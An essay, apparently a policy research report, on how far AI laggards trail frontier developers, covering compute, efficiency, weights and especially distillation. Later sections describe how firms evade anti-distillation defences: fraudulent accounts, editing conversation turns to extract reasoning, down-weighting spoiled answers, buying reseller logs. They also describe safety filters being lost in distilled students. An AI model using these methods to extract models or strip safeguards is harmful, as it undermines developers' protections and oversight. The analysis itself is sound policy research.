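ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

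The period effect captures methods the whole field shares, and the developer effect captures whatever a firm does better than others with the same compute. Ten times the compute raises the left side by 0.79, which would lift a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods improved only 7.5-fold. But better methods cut the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score by a factor of 50. A laggard trying to match last year's frontier is also trying to reach a fixed score. Limited compute is therefore a much bigger obstacle to leading than to following, at least on this one test and in data that end in early 2025.

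### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI's essay asks whether developers with little compute can make up for the shortage with efficiency. Its test is whether a technique helps them more than it helps their richer rivals. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap remains tenfold.

Scarcity plausibly makes AI developers more inventive. A firm with few chips has to use them well, and it can risk trying an unusual idea because it loses less if a training run fails. DeepSeek, for example, invented MLA and GRPO, methods that make models cheaper to run and train.

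Epoch AI thinks the advantage probably lies instead with developers that have more compute, because finding out whether a method works at scale takes a lot of it. Experiments already use most of the compute that AI developers buy. Although new ideas may not take much compute to think of, many of the most important methods came from OpenAI and Google, which had the compute. These include modern language models based on the Transformer design and models that reason before they answer.

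Some methods also work better the more compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The Transformer's advantage was equivalent to 6.3 times the compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At that rate, a developer with ten times the compute gains about 2.6 times as much from the switch. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so it's uncertain whether newer methods behave the same way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefit grows with compute.

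### Copying other people's

A laggard can also wait for a leader to find a method and then copy it. Researchers gossip, change employers and work out from public hints how a rival's system was built. A breakthrough proves that a result is possible, which makes other firms more willing to spend money pursuing it.

Within seven months, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, knowing only the outline of its design. The team published its own program, RoseTTAFold, on the same day that DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute.

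Reasoning models spread quickly too. Several developers had one within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute, though it calls its o1 figure a speculative guess. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which would make the fastest copier another leader.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a firm that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. Working out which details matter takes longer. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. Leaders also copy laggards, which is easy when the laggards publish their models.

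Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller firms such as Mistral, taking their knowledge with them, but others leave universities for the richest laboratories. The leaders pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. A new recruit can quickly explain a method, but the firm still needs the chips to use it.

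Epoch AI's test is suitable for judging whether laggards can overtake the leaders, but too strict for judging when they will match what the leaders can do today. A method that helps everyone equally leaves the tenfold compute gap unchanged, but it reduces the compute needed to match today's frontier, so laggards can get there sooner.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

The compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year as developers find better algorithms and training data. People usually call this algorithmic progress, or a gain in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today will take 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in two.

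Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate with the statistical method behind the ECI. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one recipe. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k varied so much between the Llama generations that the plausible range ran from 1 to 50.

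Other estimates are just as uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year. That figure covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and not later stages such as teaching a model to reason. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3-fold a year from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

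The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a forum post about how fast followers can match a capability that others have already reached. This is closer to a laggard's situation, because a follower can use synthetic data from stronger models and already knows that the goal is achievable. For each level of capability, the post tracks the least compute any model had used to reach it. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 per year, and by a weighted average of about 60.

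In the comments, a critic noted that results for individual levels ranged from barely any progress to a factor of many thousands, a bad sign for the method. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high numbers. The author removed both and got 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew that objection. His own forecast for the following year still implied a drop of about 13 times, so even he thought 3 was too low for followers.

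The earlier formula for a laggard with a smaller budget also works for compute. If a leader has R times the laggard's compute and efficiency improves g times a year, the delay is 12 × log R / log g months. If the laggard's compute also grows c times a year, the delay is 12 × log R / log(g × c). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year. The last column of the table assumes that laggards' compute grows at the same rate, so they still have a tenth of the leaders' compute.

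| Efficiency gain per year | Delay from a tenfold gap, if the laggard's compute stays fixed | Delay if everyone's compute grows fivefold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

The times in the middle column are longer than almost every published lag, but laggards' budgets haven't stayed fixed. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much, which would mean that laggards' compute has grown about as fast as the leaders'. With its best guess of 10 times a year, the last column gives seven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though the inputs are so rough that the exact match is luck.

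A hundredfold gap would double every figure in the table, so Lin's upper estimate is hard to reconcile with the observed lags unless laggards have other help. Distillation probably provides some of it. Leaders also don't put all their compute into one model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a tenfold gap in spending can mean a much smaller gap in the compute used to train the best model. The formula also assumes that laggards learn each new method immediately, which makes its estimates of the lag too short.

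### Getting more chips

A laggard can also try to narrow the compute gap, but American export controls and limited money make this harder for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

China's own chips don't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

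Some developers rent those chips through cloud services, and others buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the compute in China. Trade records hint that one smuggling route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

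Stopping the smuggling would delay laggards less than the loss of compute suggests, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the compute gap. If a laggard lost a third of its compute, a tenfold gap would become fifteenfold. With efficiency improving sixfold a year and everyone's compute growing fivefold a year, that would add about six weeks. Holding back the growth of a laggard's compute has a much bigger effect. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and the laggard's compute stops growing while the leader's keeps growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gap would reach fiftyfold within a year, and the delay would rise from 7 months to 20.

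### Released weights

Any developer can download an open-weight model and get its capability immediately, including firms that could never have afforded to train it. They can use the model as it is, train it further or build something smaller from it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

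By Epoch AI's test, released weights clearly favour the laggards. A leader learns something from a weaker open model, but a developer further behind gains all of its abilities. In effect, nobody with enough hardware needs to be further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model is. Using that model doesn't close the remaining gap, because it gives developers only the abilities the model already has.

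Running the largest models still takes powerful hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming card. But capabilities also move into smaller models. On 15 August 2025, Epoch AI reported that an RTX 5090, a consumer card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a set of hard science questions in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

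Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. As of late November 2026, its list of findings on open-weight models included no newer measurement of this kind. The 2025 figure may be out of date, particularly if the best recent models owe more of their ability to size.

The main obstacle to catching up through released weights is a developer's decision not to publish them, and firms change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that open models were the way forward, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, their own lag wouldn't change, but everyone who depends on their releases would fall further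 behind.

### Stolen weights

Theft could close the gap entirely. A thief who copies a leader's weights has the frontier model itself, possibly months before its release and without the developer's filters. Three terabytes of weights would take less than seven hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The thief would still need chips to run the model and wouldn't necessarily learn how to train the next one, so the gap would grow again as the leaders built better models. Preventing theft depends on the leader's own security, which can stop ordinary criminals much more easily than a state's intelligence service or a dishonest employee. A leader that is careless about security can therefore let a laggard obtain the most dangerous system in the world, and the laggard's months of delay then offer no protection.

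### What could widen the gap

Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also says that the open-weight lag widened slightly, from three months to four, though that change is weak evidence.

Larger data centres are one reason to expect more of this. The biggest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, and Epoch AI estimates that five of them held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI expects leading developers to have data centres with millions of chips soon, while export controls and weak domestic production hold back their Chinese rivals. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but the longer run is harder to predict because China may catch up in making chips. If efficiency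 improves tenfold and compute grows fivefold each year, tripling the compute gap would add about three and a half months to the lag under the formula.

Leaders can also keep more of their best models to themselves or to selected customers, which would leave rivals with less to learn from.

AI itself could widen the gap most of all. A leader can run more copies of better models to do its own research, so its lead in capability could grow even if the compute gap stayed the same. OpenAI shows signs of something like this. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month.

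But more code and more spending don't necessarily mean faster progress. In April, Epoch AI judged that the gains from AI research assistance were perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing". The best evidence against a strong effect is Epoch AI's finding that the frontier on the ECI has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. If AI were greatly speeding up research, the line should have started to bend upwards.

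A large acceleration in AI progress would probably be visible fairly soon. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. Using real data, they found that progress had nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. Other researchers had found a similar speed-up in 2024 in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

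The straight line is consistent with a modest effect, since help from AI might be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. It is also weak evidence about the next few years. Epoch AI expects the effect to grow but also sees limits. If many methods help only with more compute, automated researchers will still have to wait for chips. In a July report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers could also struggle to divide up the work and combine the results. Laggards can use AI in their research too, including open-weight models and any frontier model a leader will sell them, so the leader's advantage is only the difference between its tools and theirs.

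## Distillation and how much of the gap it closes

When a leader sells access to its model, any customer, including a rival, can save the model's answers and train another model on them. Developers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Leaders use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Laggards can use it to gain abilities that would otherwise take them far more compute.

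A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The published measurements don't settle whether this is true, since hardly any come from the models in dispute and they show that distillation helps a lot with some skills and very little with others.

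### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first chooses prompts, usually tasks that the teacher can do and the student can't. A single such prompt looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and back every insight with complete reasoning. Anthropic recognises distillation when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

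The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), each student trained on 4,000 saved answers and received nothing else from the teacher, neither its parameters nor its training data.

Even a strong teacher makes mistakes, so the developer filters its answers. For *PassNet* (2026), a study of code that makes neural networks run faster, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 two tries at each of 4,476 tasks and kept the 3,899 attempts that scored above a minimum. Developers can also rewrite the answers they keep. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

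During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and an algorithm adjusts the student's parameters to make each of the teacher's tokens more likely. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is especially useful for training a student, which is one reason leaders hide or summarise it.

The teacher can also judge the student's work. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned high marks. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on competition mathematics. For each problem, the teacher wrote four solutions, compared them with the student's eight attempts and drew up four to twelve weighted criteria. It then checked every attempt against those criteria.

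In one of their problems, n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 has to be divisible by 2024. No whole number n works, because the first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the total is odd. One attempt included this factorisation but not a complete proof, and earned 17 of 22 points. Another contained a made-up derivation and a guess of 337, and earned 5. A judge that gave each attempt a single overall mark scored them 0.70 and 0.55, which would have taught the student much less about the difference.

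### Written answers and full probabilities

In its original, stricter sense, distillation means training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. A developer with access to the probabilities gets these percentages from one query, while a developer who sees only the text gets the word "Canberra" and would have to repeat the query many times to estimate them.

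The two kinds of training also minimise different quantities:

- with probabilities: the sum, over all possible tokens, of p(teacher) × ln(p(teacher) / p(student))
- with text only: −ln p(student), for each token that the teacher actually wrote

The first is zero when teacher and student agree completely. It needs information that is often unavailable from closed models, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out for web agents, so laggards usually have to work with text.

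That protects the leaders less than one might expect. Hong and colleagues distilled a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters into one with 4 billion and averaged the results over four mathematics competitions.

| Method | Student's average score | Share of the gap to the teacher closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.6% | 0% |
| Training on saved answers | 17.3% | 4% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 32.8% | 42% |
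| Teacher as judge, using text only | 45.9% | 74% |
| (The teacher itself) | 56.5% | 100% |

The teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to whether a solution was right. When a correct attempt was compared with an incorrect one, the list of criteria ranked the correct one higher 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The teacher can assign a higher probability to a fluent mistake in its own style than to a correct solution in another style.

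These results come from small models and one kind of task. When Hong and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.2 as the teacher and judge, the student model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 24% to 65%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%.

### How close students get

The best-known public example is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used it as the teacher for several smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI compared the results. (Epoch AI counts this as distillation in the strict sense, but Ahead of AI explains that DeepSeek trained the small models on R1's written outputs. The results are therefore evidence about what a laggard could do with text alone.)

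| Model | AIME | MATH (easier mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of these students kept most of R1's performance with about a twentieth of its 671 billion parameters. The smallest still did well on MATH, but on GPQA's four-option science questions it lost most of R1's advantage over guessing, which would earn about 25%.

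More data doesn't make up for a student model being too small. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters performed worse than its teacher even with more examples, cleaner examples or longer training, while one with 4 billion parameters outperformed the same teacher. This size limit is a minor obstacle for Chinese laggards because their best models are large.

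The share of the gap that distillation closes also depends on the skill. In *PassNet*, training on fewer than 4,000 examples raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the paper's task from 0.139 to 0.371. Frontier models scored about 0.410, so the training closed 86% of the gap. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), distilling a very small model to summarise texts closed 92% of its gap in getting the length right but 12% in staying faithful to the source.

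Distillation's effect on the capability gap depends on how much compute it saves across many skills at once, and the evidence on that is poor. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach their GPQA scores and at least hundreds of times less for MATH, but these are only two benchmarks. For broader evidence, it cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat similar models with a sixth of the training tokens, partly through distillation. It also cites OpenAI's "mini" models. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities by a factor of several, but less than ten.

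If efficiency improves tenfold a year and everyone's compute grows fivefold, the earlier formula gives a seven-month delay from a tenfold compute gap. A threefold saving would shorten that delay by about 3.4 months, and a fivefold saving by about 4.9 months. These figures probably overstate the effect of distillation, because estimates of efficiency gains come partly from models that may have used it already.

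### What distillation can't replace

A student trained on saved answers has never practiced recovering from its own mistakes. Developers teach this skill mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from the results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made the teacher. It started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, put the model through large-scale reinforcement learning, trained it on selected outputs and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The small Qwen models benefited from this work without repeating it, but they depended on DeepSeek having done it.

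Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, doubts that copying can give a model good reasoning across many kinds of tasks. Laggards would still have to build practice environments and pay for the reinforcement learning. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) supports this on a small scale. Researchers trained a small agent that could consult a stronger adviser, then tested it without the adviser. It scored 59.8 when training combined distillation on its own attempts with rewards for success, 55.4 when the distillation part imitated the adviser's responses instead, and 47.5 without distillation.

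The student also needs a good base model, which requires pretraining on a great deal of text. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation matters mainly for post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Losing access to leaders' models would therefore first hurt a firm's updates between flagship releases. The firm would struggle to build the flagships themselves if it were cut off from chips.

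### Why safeguards can get lost on the way

A student model copies the behaviour in its training examples. If those examples are all coding tasks, it sees few refusals and is unlikely to learn to refuse. The leader's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't appear in the examples. A student can still learn to refuse if its developer includes refusals in the examples or trains it to refuse separately. Z.ai evidently did something like this, since GLM-5.2 turned down many openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests.

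The leader's filters affect what a student can learn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attempt by Zhipu (Z.ai) to copy Claude Fable's skill in cyberattacks before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's filters spoiled the answers, and Zhipu gave up on copying Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the leading model of another American laboratory, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, because they thought both had weaker safeguards. If this account is right, Anthropic's filters kept Zhipu from learning to hack from Fable, but Zhipu learned from a less careful developer's model instead, so what a laggard can learn this way depends on the least careful frontier developer.

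Filters on dangerous subjects may not stop distillation from passing on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people gain such capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures and has a commercial interest in making distillation look dangerous.

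### The accusations and the denials

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It used network addresses, account data and in some cases information from other firms to attribute over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI and Google reported attacks that month too, according to Lawfare. One on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries.

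Many people were unsympathetic to Anthropic's complaint. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from writers who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is entitled to complain, but not to how much the laggards gained from distillation.

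Anthropic's September account covers seven Chinese laboratories and nearly 200 million exchanges.

| Firm | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the firm did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
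| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already copied |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | No period given | Bought records of other people's conversations with Claude |
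| MiniMax | No figure | No period given | Sold access to American models through a shell company |

The American government has also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the claim on 22 July, a week after the release of Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks, which is too short for a full training run but perhaps long enough for some late post-training. Anthropic's September account doesn't support the claim about Fable either. According to that account, most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Opus models, and the only attempt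 to distill Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Kratsios also alleged Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. If both accusations are true, it is even harder to tell how much of Kimi K3's performance came from distillation.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these firms' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberInsider reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

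Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industry, and that Beijing encourages distillation in general but doesn't tell firms to copy American models. These records show that the practice is common more convincingly than any firm's accusation does, because the people doing it wrote them. But the examples in The Straits Times involve older teacher models, such as o1 and GPT-4o, so they don't show what went into the leading Chinese models of 2026.

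Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Beijing called the American allegations "unfounded" and described distillation as common across the industry, Financial Express reports. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete promise. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

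### Why millions of exchanges prove little

Even if Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude are exact, they don't measure how much the laggards learned. Some exchanges served Moonshot's customers, and Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant. In February, Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, yet by December Moonshot had the best open-weight model.

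The volumes are also far larger than distillation seems to need. DeepSeek made its small Qwen models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI, following Lambert, assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 trillion tokens, almost 400 times as many. If Anthropic had blocked nine tenths of them, Alibaba would still have had nearly 40 times DeepSeek's amount. Most of the exchanges may have been useless for training, but the comparison suggests that a crackdown has to block nearly all exchanges before a shortage of data holds a laggard back.

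Some people look for evidence of distillation by comparing which words and phrases different models overuse. Epoch AI mentions that such comparisons suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but it isn't sure how much weight they deserve.

### The crackdown of 2026

The leaders made distillation harder during 2026. Anthropic strengthened its detection systems when it launched Fable 5 in June. It bans accounts it links to distillation and asks customers it finds suspicious for identification. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting a model to reveal its reasoning. CISA advises developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, according to AFCEA.

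Laboratory tests suggest that such measures don't fully prevent distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which the leader spoils its answers and the student chooses which ones to learn from. The student does best by weighting each answer in proportion to e^(ηv), where v is how much the answer would teach it and a higher η makes it more selective. A worthless answer, such as one that repeats the same word over and over, then counts for almost nothing. Against the best existing defences, students that did this scored about 50% higher than students that trained on everything equally. Summaries didn't stop distillation either, since even unselective students learned something from commercial models' summaries. The main tests used school and competition mathematics, and spoiling answers may work better or worse on long agent tasks.

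Reports from inside the laggards suggest a stronger effect. In late November, people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that the crackdown had slowed both firms. Their account, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much laggards depend on distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. On 23 November the firm instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model.

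It is a rough experiment, because the sources are anonymous and a firm that is running late has a reason to blame somebody else. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion for GLM-5.4, so it might have been late anyway. By contrast, Moonshot's lag at release fell by a month between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's count, even though K3.1 Pro came out months after Anthropic began tightening its defences. Moonshot may have collected its data earlier, but the public scores show no slowdown so far.

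One source told Reuters that as Claude and GPT became harder to copy, Moonshot also began distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases had become attractive sources of data. A single leader's defences therefore mostly change which leader the laggards copy. Stopping distillation would require every developer with a model worth copying to defend it, including Meta, which itself trails the frontier.

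### The chip rule is a separate shock

An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and officials will decide case by case. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

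The rule came too late to explain why GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, but it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, and one source said it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around mid-2027. This forecast is about access to chips and doesn't measure the value of distillation, although The Business Times reports the two together.

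A developer's lag grows between releases, so its average lag is higher when releases are further apart. If every major release were 2.1 months behind on its first day, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and there were no smaller releases in between, the lag would average 5.1 months with a major release every six months and 8.1 months with one every twelve.

The effect will differ between firms. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the switch to Chinese chips could make the laggards harder to cut off later.

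### If access stays closed

If distillation cuts the compute a laggard needs by a factor of three to five, then losing it completely would add about three and a half to five months to the lag, on the same assumptions as before. A laggard four months behind would then be seven and a half to nine months behind. If danger doubles every four months, that laggard would have to be about four times as careless as the leader to add as much risk, instead of twice as careless. Cutting off distillation completely would therefore noticeably strengthen the case for concentrating on the leaders.

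The change would take time to show, because a lag measured back to when the leaders were at the laggards' current level grows by at most one day per day. If the leaders had shut laggards out completely in September, the lag could have grown by at most three months by early December. The modest evidence so far is therefore compatible with a large effect later. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios had already argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time.

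Leaders probably can't stop distillation completely, though, because a laggard doesn't have to query their models itself. Many people in countries where Anthropic sells no access use Claude through resellers, some of which save the conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records from data vendors, and that MiniMax's shell company offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. This traffic comes from people doing ordinary work, so it lacks the repetitive prompts that give a distiller away. Bans and identity checks can hinder the resellers, but they can't recall conversations already saved.

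Purchased records are a poorer source than live access. The buyer can't choose the questions, and the records may contain only a summary of the reasoning. The buyer also can't use saved conversations to grade the student's own attempts, and grading those attempts was by far the most effective method in the experiments by Hong and colleagues. A laggard could use its own best model or another firm's open-weight model as the judge, but it would lose the frontier model's judgement. The records also become less useful with each new frontier model, since a student can't learn what Fable 5.2 does better from conversations with Claude Opus 4.7.

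## What happens when laggards reach a dangerous capability

When a laggard takes months longer to reach a dangerous capability, the delay postpones the harm but doesn't reduce it unless other people use the time to prepare.

AISI describes how this could work for cyberattacks. A dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, whose developer can restrict and monitor access. Defenders with access use the model to find and fix weaknesses. Later, the same skill becomes available without comparable safeguards. The time in between is the preparation window. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which suggests that the window is short.

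The window between a leader reaching a dangerous capability and misusers gaining access to it is usually about as long as the laggards' lag, but the two can differ. The window stays open if a laggard catches up but keeps its weights private and its filters strong, and it may never open if the leader's own filters are easy to bypass.

### Adaptation buffers

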